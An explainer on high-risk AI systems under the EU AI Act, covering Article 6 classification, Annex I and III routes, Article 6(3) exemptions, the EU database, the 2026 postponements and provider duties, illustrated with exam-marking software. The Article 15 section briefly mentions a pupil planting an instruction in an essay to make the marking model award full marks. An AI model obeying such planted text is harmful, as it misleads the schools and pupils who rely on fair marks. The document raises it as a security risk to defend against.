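# High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: classification, duties and fundamental rights impact assessments

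## What makes an AI system high-risk, and from what date do the rules apply?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight before companies and authorities may sell or use them. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers.

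None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### The four levels of risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, presents the law as a pyramid with four levels. The top level consists of practices that Article 5 bans, including certain kinds of social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems form the second level. The third consists of systems that carry only transparency duties, so that people can tell, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act leaves the rest, such as spam filters, almost entirely unregulated.

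The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that it is a machine. The high-risk label does not make a use lawful. A police force that wants to run a risk-scoring system still needs a basis for it in other law.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

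Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well enough for a CV-ranking program, but less well for a general-purpose assistant, which can write a poem or rank job applicants even though its provider may have had neither use in mind.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text on how to apply Article 6, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently rule those uses out. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials contradict the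 exclusion. An assistant is therefore high-risk if its terms forbid hiring decisions but the provider's website shows it shortlisting candidates.

This reading is open to challenge. Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring has not specified it as a purpose. Article 25(1) also implies that some general-purpose systems start outside the high-risk category, because it treats anyone who later repurposes such a system for a high-risk use as its provider. But a narrower reading would reward vagueness, because providers would have fewer duties the less they wrote about their products. The Commission does let providers avoid the high-risk category if they state the limits on use clearly and concretely and keep to them in all their materials.

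### The product route: Article 6(1) and Annex I

Annex I lists EU product laws, which cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, among other products. An AI system becomes high-risk through this route only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party. This is usually a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to carry out such checks.

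Software that reads brain scans and alerts doctors to signs of a stroke is high-risk because it meets both conditions. It meets the first because its maker sells it as a diagnostic aid, which makes it a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, one of the laws in Annex I. It meets the second because that regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in risk class IIa or higher, where a notified body must take part in the assessment. A class I device, which its maker can generally certify alone, would not meet the second condition.

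Under the European Commission's draft, a smart thermostat that learns a household's routines and adjusts the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would leave people cold or paying more for energy but would not endanger them. A program that optimises combustion in a gas boiler also exists to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The same reasoning applies to a system that times lift doors. The provider may intend it only to make the doors work quickly and efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone.

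These examples rest on the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A part qualifies if it has a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps both tests and clarifies that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The legislature said it was concerned that the old wording could cover more systems than the risks justified. In practice the change looks modest, because the Commission had already given the term the same meaning in its draft two months earlier.

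Two new paragraphs in Article 6 are harder to reconcile. Under Article 6(1a), a system that serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, "notwithstanding" Article 6(1a). The gas-boiler program fits both descriptions, so Article 6(1b) prevails and the program is a safety component. A provider therefore has to consider both the purpose of its system and what would happen if the system failed. The effects of failure are harder to assess, and providers and authorities are likely to disagree about them.

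The wording also leaves a gap for property damage, because the definition covers danger to persons or property but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, a program that only optimises a connected appliance could flood an empty flat if it failed. Article 6(1a) seems to exclude this program, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly include it again, although the definition alone would cover it.

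Under Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment no longer counts towards the second condition if the product needs it only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

A product law may let the manufacturer skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The European Commission considers that the product still meets the second condition, since otherwise manufacturers could choose their own risk class by choosing a procedure. It points to the new toy safety regulation, where the legislature adopted the same logic. Under the amending regulation, the high-risk label does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to go to a notified body where the product law leaves a choice.

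In 2026, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to avoid overlaps between two sets of rules. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the AI Act's own high-risk requirements. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, which has covered vehicles and aviation from the start, and the requirements are to be introduced through the sectoral laws instead. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person steps into its cell can therefore still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its maker's resulting duties will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add these duties to that regulation by delegated act (secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block), and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

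### The use route: Article 6(2) and Annex III

Annex III gives a closed list of uses in each of eight areas, and it covers a system only if the system's intended purpose matches a listed use. The European Commission notes that human involvement makes no difference at this stage, so a program that ranks job applicants stays on the list even if a recruiter can overrule it. The Commission also assesses linked components, including AI agents, as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, so splitting a system into modules does not take it off the list. Under the Article 6(3) filter, a provider can still treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm.

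**Employment.** The first listed use is recruitment or selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. This covers a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview, but not a tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy, because the employer neither controls the tool nor sees its recommendations. The second listed use covers decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, as well as allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. It includes gig work, so it covers an app that allocates tasks based on behaviour by withholding delivery slots from couriers with low acceptance rates.

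In **education and vocational training**, the list covers four uses: deciding on access, admission or assignment to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the level of education a person should receive or can access; and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. It includes a program that marks entrance examinations but not one that assigns lecture rooms, because assigning rooms doesn't involve evaluating students.

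**Credit and insurance.** Credit and insurance belong to the wider area of essential private and public services, which also includes decisions on eligibility for public benefits and the handling of emergency calls. The credit entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It covers a score built from payment behaviour and income to support a mortgage decision, but not a program that only values the house offered as security. The European Commission would also exclude systems used solely for products it regards as non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. This exclusion is contestable because the credit entry does not make this distinction. The Commission derives it from the heading of the area and from recital 58.

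The insurance entry in the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. It includes a system that reviews life insurance applications using age, health and family history, but not one that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, even though the result matters to the patient. Car and home insurance are not on the list.

**Law enforcement.** The five uses, by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, are:

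- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- polygraphs and similar tools;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting offences.

Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The fourth use is close to a prohibited practice, because Article 5 bans predictions of criminality based solely on profiling or personality traits. Under the European Commission's draft, the list covers a system that gives detained young suspects a reoffending score, but not one that forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood without linking them to identifiable people.

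**Migration, asylum and border control.** The list covers AI systems used as polygraphs or similar tools; to assess the security, irregular-migration or health risk that a person poses; to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications and related complaints; and to detect, recognise or identify people, except when checking travel documents. It includes a score that border guards use to send a traveller to a second check, but not forecasts of passenger numbers for staffing, as long as nobody applies them to an individual traveller.

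Of the other three areas, biometrics covers remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Critical infrastructure covers only safety components used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Justice and democratic processes covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, and systems for influencing elections, referendums or voting behaviour.

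The Commission can change this list without a full legislative procedure. It reviews the list every year. Under Article 7, it may add a use by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It may delete a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Adding a ninth area, or a new product law to Annex I, would require new legislation.

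### Why the dates moved, and what applies when

Under the original Act the duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. By then much of what companies needed in order to comply was missing. The European Union gives two reasons for the delay in recital 40 of the amending regulation: standards and guidance were late, and so were the member states in setting up their national authorities. The Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. (The European Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not match the regulation's own record of the votes.)

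| Date | What starts to apply, or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
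| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of older large EU IT systems |

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system placed on the market before the high-risk rules start only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. According to recital 39, the relevant date is set by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold a single unit in time may keep selling units of the same model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

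A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years, while a rival launched a month later would have to comply from the first sale. How much this matters depends on what counts as a "significant" change to software that its maker updates every few weeks. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider had not planned for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Routine updates would probably not meet that definition, but a new use would.

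Article 111(2) sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III", but Article 113 gives different parts of that chapter different dates. The sensible reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This date was already in the original Act, as the European Commission's draft of May 2026 confirms, although some summaries present it as new in 2026. The same is true of the separate deadline for AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records. Components that enter use before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

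The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 49, on registering systems in the EU database, is in Section 5. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, is in a different chapter. Going by the text of Article 113 alone, both articles have applied since 2 August 2026.

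They probably have no effect yet. Both presuppose a high-risk AI system, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply before December 2027. Article 111(2) supports this reading, since it exempts the operators of systems sold before the cut-off, which include every system now on the market, from nearly the whole Act. But somebody refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that the legislature could easily have postponed Article 86 too. The first reading seems stronger, but Recital 40 does not address the point, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle it authoritatively.

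The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft predates the amending regulation, so its sections on safety components and machinery and its cut-off date for older systems need revision. Its Annex III examples are still the most detailed official indication of which systems count as high-risk under that annex.

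## When does a system in a listed area escape the label, and what does the EU database record?

A system with an intended purpose listed in Annex III is high-risk by default, but its provider can take it out of the category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This exemption mostly applies to clerical tools used in sensitive areas, such as a program that books job interviews. Like the other classification rules for Annex III, it starts to apply on 2 December 2027.

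### The four conditions

Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces in full, a listed system qualifies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier ones, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
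- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a use in Annex III.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that meets one condition qualifies for the exemption even if some risk remains. In the Commission's view, the words about significant risk do not add a further test, so nobody has to assess the harm separately. Because the list of conditions is exhaustive, a provider cannot exempt a system that meets none of them by arguing that it is harmless in practice.

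The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it requires that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under Recital 53, a system has no such influence if it does not affect the substance of the decision, and thereby its outcome. A system can therefore meet the wording of a condition and still not qualify for the exemption because it influences the result. Relying on the exemption still carries risk because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether many tools have this influence.

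**Narrow procedural tasks** include structuring data, sorting documents into categories and finding duplicates. In a visa office, a program could scan each file, sort its papers into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it labelled some papers "less useful", hid documents or suggested next steps, because it would be evaluating the evidence.

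The condition on **finished human work** covers a program that flags contradictions in a completed report, but not one that proposes a substantially different answer. The Commission points out that the legislature wrote "improve" and not "review". No change may alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected.

Under the **pattern detection** exemption, a system may compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and a person may then change the result after a meaningful review. Recital 53 gives the example of a program that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose its own new assessment.

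**Preparatory tasks** come before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends what to do with the current claim cannot.

Article 6(3) is an exception to Article 6(2) only, so it does not cover AI in regulated products. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes cannot avoid the high-risk label by arguing that the software merely prepares the doctor's diagnosis.

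### Why profiling always defeats the exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Because AI systems always process data automatically, in practice a provider only has to check whether its system uses personal data and is meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

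Not all use of personal data is profiling. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. The Commission also describes a customs system that assesses consignments by container number, routing and payment method. The system uses information about the businesses involved but evaluates the goods, not a person.

Profiling rules out the exemption only for systems listed in Annex III. A music service that predicts what its listeners will enjoy profiles them, but the rule does not affect it because Annex III does not mention music recommendations. Without the rule, the provider of a personality test for job applicants could claim the exemption by calling the score "preparatory" because a recruiter looks at it later. The drawback is that a minor profile rules out the exemption just as a decisive one does.

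### Three recruitment tools

Recruitment shows how the conditions and the profiling rule work together.

A tool that converts CVs to a common format is exempt. In its draft guidelines, the Commission accepts that converting files, or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighting them, can be a preparatory task. It also considers exempt a program that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search. The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The error doesn't change the classification, but the final guidelines should correct it because providers must enter the condition they rely on in the EU database. A provider could cite both conditions, since the Commission accepts that they can overlap.

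A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The Commission's example compares CVs, skills and past placements with a job description and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" or a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters may override it, but its scores are a main input to their decision, and it could rank women or people with disabilities lower. It meets none of the four conditions. Even if it met one, it would probably still be high-risk under the profiling rule, because it uses personal data to judge how suitable each applicant is. The Commission does not mention profiling in the ranking example, but it does for a similar tool that runs background checks and sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk.

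A tool that flags departures from a recruiter's past decisions can be high-risk or exempt. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for such departures before recruitment is complete and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It could meet the pattern-detection condition, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The profiling rule applies to anyone the system evaluates, not only the applicants. In another example, a system that searches anonymised records of past hiring for bias and inconsistency is exempt because the decisions are complete and it evaluates no identifiable person.

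Many real tools would fall between these examples. Suppose a program reports that a named recruiter rejected a candidate whom that recruiter would normally have invited. The report looks like profiling, because performance at work is a standard example of what profiling evaluates. Yet recital 53 treats a check on one teacher's grading as a typical exempt case. The two are consistent if the program flags the unusual decision without rating the person who made it. The Commission's example from public administration supports this reading, since it exempts a check on past eligibility decisions because the system does not evaluate staff performance.

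Small changes in function can also determine whether a tool is exempt. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt. If the program chooses the required qualifications itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements help determine who can get the job.

### Human review, modules and agents

Having a person take the final decision does not remove a system from the Annex III list and does little to exempt it under the filter, though providers often cite it in response to concerns about such tools. The Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring someone to approve its output. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight also exempted them.

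Another, practical reason is that human review may come after the system has already influenced the outcome. In the background-check example, a recruiter formally reviews the files, but applicants marked "high risk" may drop down the list or out of it before anyone opens theirs.

Dividing the work between modules does not exempt a system either. Suppose one AI agent extracts data from CVs, another compares the data with the vacancy, and a third invites the best matches to interview. The first and third agents might each be exempt if sold alone. But if the provider configures the agents to select candidates together, the Commission treats all three as one high-risk system.

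A function remains eligible for the exemption if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case. An interview scheduler that runs independently of the ranking software meets this test fairly easily. A CV converter is harder to place because its purpose is to supply data to the next step. If an employer connects it to another firm's ranking tool, the ranking tool is high-risk in any case, but the draft leaves room for dispute over whether the converter becomes part of the same system.

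### Who checks the provider's decision?

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the decision before the system goes on sale. This is a weakness because an exemption frees the provider and its customers from their high-risk duties in Chapter III, which makes the product easier to sell.

A provider that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk must document its assessment and register the system in the EU database before putting it on the market or into service. Under the Commission's draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why it falls under Annex III, identify the condition that applies and give reasons, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give the assessment to national authorities on request.

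Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can evaluate the classification and require the provider to bring the system into compliance. It can also fine the provider for misclassifying the system to circumvent the high-risk rules. That purpose may be hard to prove if the provider has a plausible assessment on file, but the authority can still order it to correct the classification.

These powers are substantial, but an authority can use them only if it knows which systems to examine. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the database and on the authorities themselves, which several member states were late in setting up. The Commission also encourages organisations that buy AI systems to look up claimed exemptions in the database, which gives them a way to question doubtful ones.

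### What the EU database records

Article 71 requires the Commission to set up and maintain the database. Providers must register themselves and their Annex III systems, including those exempted from the high-risk label, before putting the systems on the market or into service. Public authorities, EU institutions and those acting on their behalf must also register their use of a high-risk system.

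Private deployers do not have to register their use of a high-risk system. If a supermarket chain and a city council both use the same ranking tool to hire staff, the database will show the tool and the council's use of it, but not the supermarket's. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires that the public be able to read and search the database, except for a restricted section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Biometric systems belong in that section only if they serve one of these areas, so the entry for a biometric system that a private company uses for another purpose would be public. The table combines the current list of entries in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* with the limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*.

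| Who registers | Public section | Restricted section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, data used and operating logic, status, any notified-body certificate, member states where available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, status, member states where available |
| Provider of an exempted system | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, condition relied on, status | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, status |
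| Public body using a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the fundamental rights and any data protection impact assessments | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these areas can see the restricted section. *Annex II*, a copy of the Act's lists published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the items that may be left out of the entries for police, migration and border systems.

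Secrecy is plausibly justified for some of these items, since details of how a border system works could help people evade it. But the restriction covers much more than such details. A traveller sent to a second check because of a risk score cannot use the database to find out that the system exists or who made it. For exempted systems in these areas, the database does not show even the supervising authorities which condition the provider relies on, so they will have to ask for the assessment.

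### Is the database running?

A version of the database is online, but it appears to be a trial. In August 2026 the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* was labelled "POC", presumably short for "proof of concept". However, its welcome page describes the site as the official database and says that providers must register.

The starting date is also in dispute. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty to register as formally applying from 2 August 2026. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* quotes a report that registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027. The later date makes more sense, since Article 49 probably has no effect until the classification rules apply. The same reasoning covers exempted systems,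 because a provider registers one only after concluding under Article 6(3) that the system is not high-risk.

The database may also miss many older tools. Article 49(2) requires a provider to register an exempted system before putting it on the market or into service. Under that wording, the provider of a CV converter already on sale when the duty takes effect might never have to register it.

### The dispute over registering exempted systems

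In its Digital Omnibus on AI of November 2025, the Commission proposed to end the registration of exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but the public would have had no list of these systems. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the omnibus on 20 January 2026.

The Parliament and the Council then rejected the plan to end registration, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* by the law firm Cooley. They kept the duty but reduced what providers must enter. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) describes the same compromise. The European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the amending regulation, but argues that simpler entries would reduce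 costs and be more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk.

The legislators deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* still shows the original wording. Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered the system not high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available.

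Without point 7, the public can see which condition a provider claims but not why. If a provider registered a hiring tool as performing a preparatory task, a rejected applicant could not tell whether the provider had assessed the tool carefully or claimed the condition for convenience. The reasons are in the provider's own assessment, which national authorities can request but which the Act gives the public no right to see. Without point 9, a trade union in Portugal cannot find out from the database which exempted hiring tools are available there.

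By comparison, omitting the public summary seems to save providers little work, since they must write down their reasons anyway, although some firms may worry about revealing how their products function. The omission could also make the filter harder to improve. Under Article 6, the Commission may add or change conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that other listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Published summaries would have let researchers and civil society groups compare how providers use each condition and supply some of that evidence.

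The legislators did not update Article 49, which still requires the information in point 9 for exempted systems in the restricted section, although that point no longer exists. The authorities that supervise police and border systems have therefore also lost the list of countries where an exempted system is available. Recital 22 gives no specific reason for withholding this list from them.

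## What must a provider do before and after putting a high-risk system on the market?

A provider that cannot exempt its system must build it to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, check that it meets them, and monitor it after sale. For systems listed in Annex III, these duties start in December 2027.

Software that marks school exams is on the list because it evaluates learning outcomes, and it does not qualify for an exemption because its marks shape the result. Suppose a small company trains such software on essay papers that examiners have already marked, then sells it to schools, where teachers confirm or change each mark.

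### Risks and training data

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* gives the current wording of the requirements, copied from the official consolidated text. Under Article 9, the company must identify, estimate and reduce the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the software might penalise pupils with dyslexia for spelling in a history exam, or reward long answers over good ones. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a teacher approving a whole stack of marks unread. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life, using data from actual use.

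The company must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It must then control the risks that remain, and give the schools information and, where appropriate, training. So if the company can correct the spelling problem, it must do so rather than just warn about it in the manual. Before sale, the company must test the software against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. The Act prescribes no figures, but the company could require, for example, that 95% of marks fall within two points of a senior examiner's. It must also consider whether the software is likely to harm people under 18, since nearly all the students it marks are under 18.

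Article 10 covers the data for training, validating and testing the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must consider where the papers came from, how its staff cleaned and labelled them, and what it assumes the data measure. A mark on an old paper records one examiner's opinion, so software that learns to predict such marks also learns the examiners' prejudices. The company must look for such biases and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. Papers from selective schools in one country, for example, may not represent the work of pupils elsewhere who write in their second language.

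### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether the software marks dyslexic pupils down, the company may need to know which pupils are dyslexic. That is health data. EU data protection law generally forbids processing it, as it does data on ethnicity or religion, unless an exception applies. The European Union created one in 2026 with Article 4a, which replaces a narrower rule in Article 10(5). The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the company must meet all of these conditions:

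- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
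- Its processing records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The company would therefore have to consider other methods first. It could insert typical spelling errors into otherwise identical essays and compare the marks. This might work for dyslexia, but it would be harder to simulate how ethnic background affects a pupil's writing. Read strictly, the condition on other parties stops the company from giving the data to an outside auditor, although an independent audit is a sensible way to look for bias.

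The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also lets deployers of these systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use sensitive data under the same conditions. It does not oblige them to look for bias. More organisations may therefore find discrimination, but more will also hold sensitive data. Recital 9 of the amending regulation indicates that providers may already rely on the article to test their systems before the high-risk rules begin.

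### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show how the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. For a system that marks exams, useful entries would include the software version, the proposed mark and any change the teacher made.

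Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the retention periods. The company must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs it controls for at least six months. The period for logs must suit the system's purpose, so six months would probably be too short where pupils have a year to appeal. If the software runs on a school's own servers, the school may control the logs and have to keep them.

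Article 13 requires the provider to give schools instructions they can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. They must also give results for particular groups of people "when appropriate". Such results seem clearly appropriate for exam software, because an average can hide much worse results for bilingual pupils.

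### Oversight, accuracy and security

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. A teacher must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its marks, and stop it. The design must also help teachers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. An "approve all" button would encourage this bias. The company can build safeguards into the software, such as showing the passages that led to a mark, or specify measures for the school, such as having teachers mark a sample of papers before they see the software's results.

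The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without figures. If the exam software continues to learn after sale, it could train on its own errors, because teachers would confirm most of its marks and the software would then learn from the confirmed marks. The company must eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. It must also protect the system against manipulated inputs. For example, a pupil might add an instruction to an essay telling the language model behind the software to award full marks.

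If the software meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, it also meets the security requirements of Article 15 to the extent that the company's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them.

### Quality management and conformity assessment

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. Banks can meet most of this requirement by following the governance rules in financial services law, but they still need the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

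The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments set out the procedure for each type of system.

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, including education, hiring and credit | Provider's internal control | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses internal control or outside assessment | Optional |
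| Biometrics, where standards and specifications are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | Outside assessment of quality management and documentation | Yes |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, which also covers the AI requirements | Depends on the product law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt as an alternative to standards. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

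The exam company checks its own software, although it has an interest in passing. The Commission can adopt a delegated act requiring notified bodies to assess systems in the other Annex III areas. It must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until it adopts such an act, no outside body has to examine the exam software before schools use it.

Software that detects strokes follows the medical device procedure instead, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. A product law's procedure applies even if the system is also listed in Annex III. If a product law lets manufacturers skip the notified body, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent rules in product law can limit the AI Act's duties.

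Under a transitional rule, notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess AI requirements if an authority has checked that they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes this permission as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would mean it expires before the product duties begin. But the article sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that applies in time can probably continue.

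Once the exam software passes its assessment, the company draws up an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the software continues to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The software could therefore learn from each summer's papers within set limits, but adapting it to select pupils for admission would require a new assessment.

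### Why the standards matter, and why they are late

Harmonised standards turn terms such as "sufficiently representative" into methods that an engineer can follow. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers. Providers do not have to use the standards, but without them the exam company must find its own methods, describe them in its quality management system and defend them if an authority disagrees.

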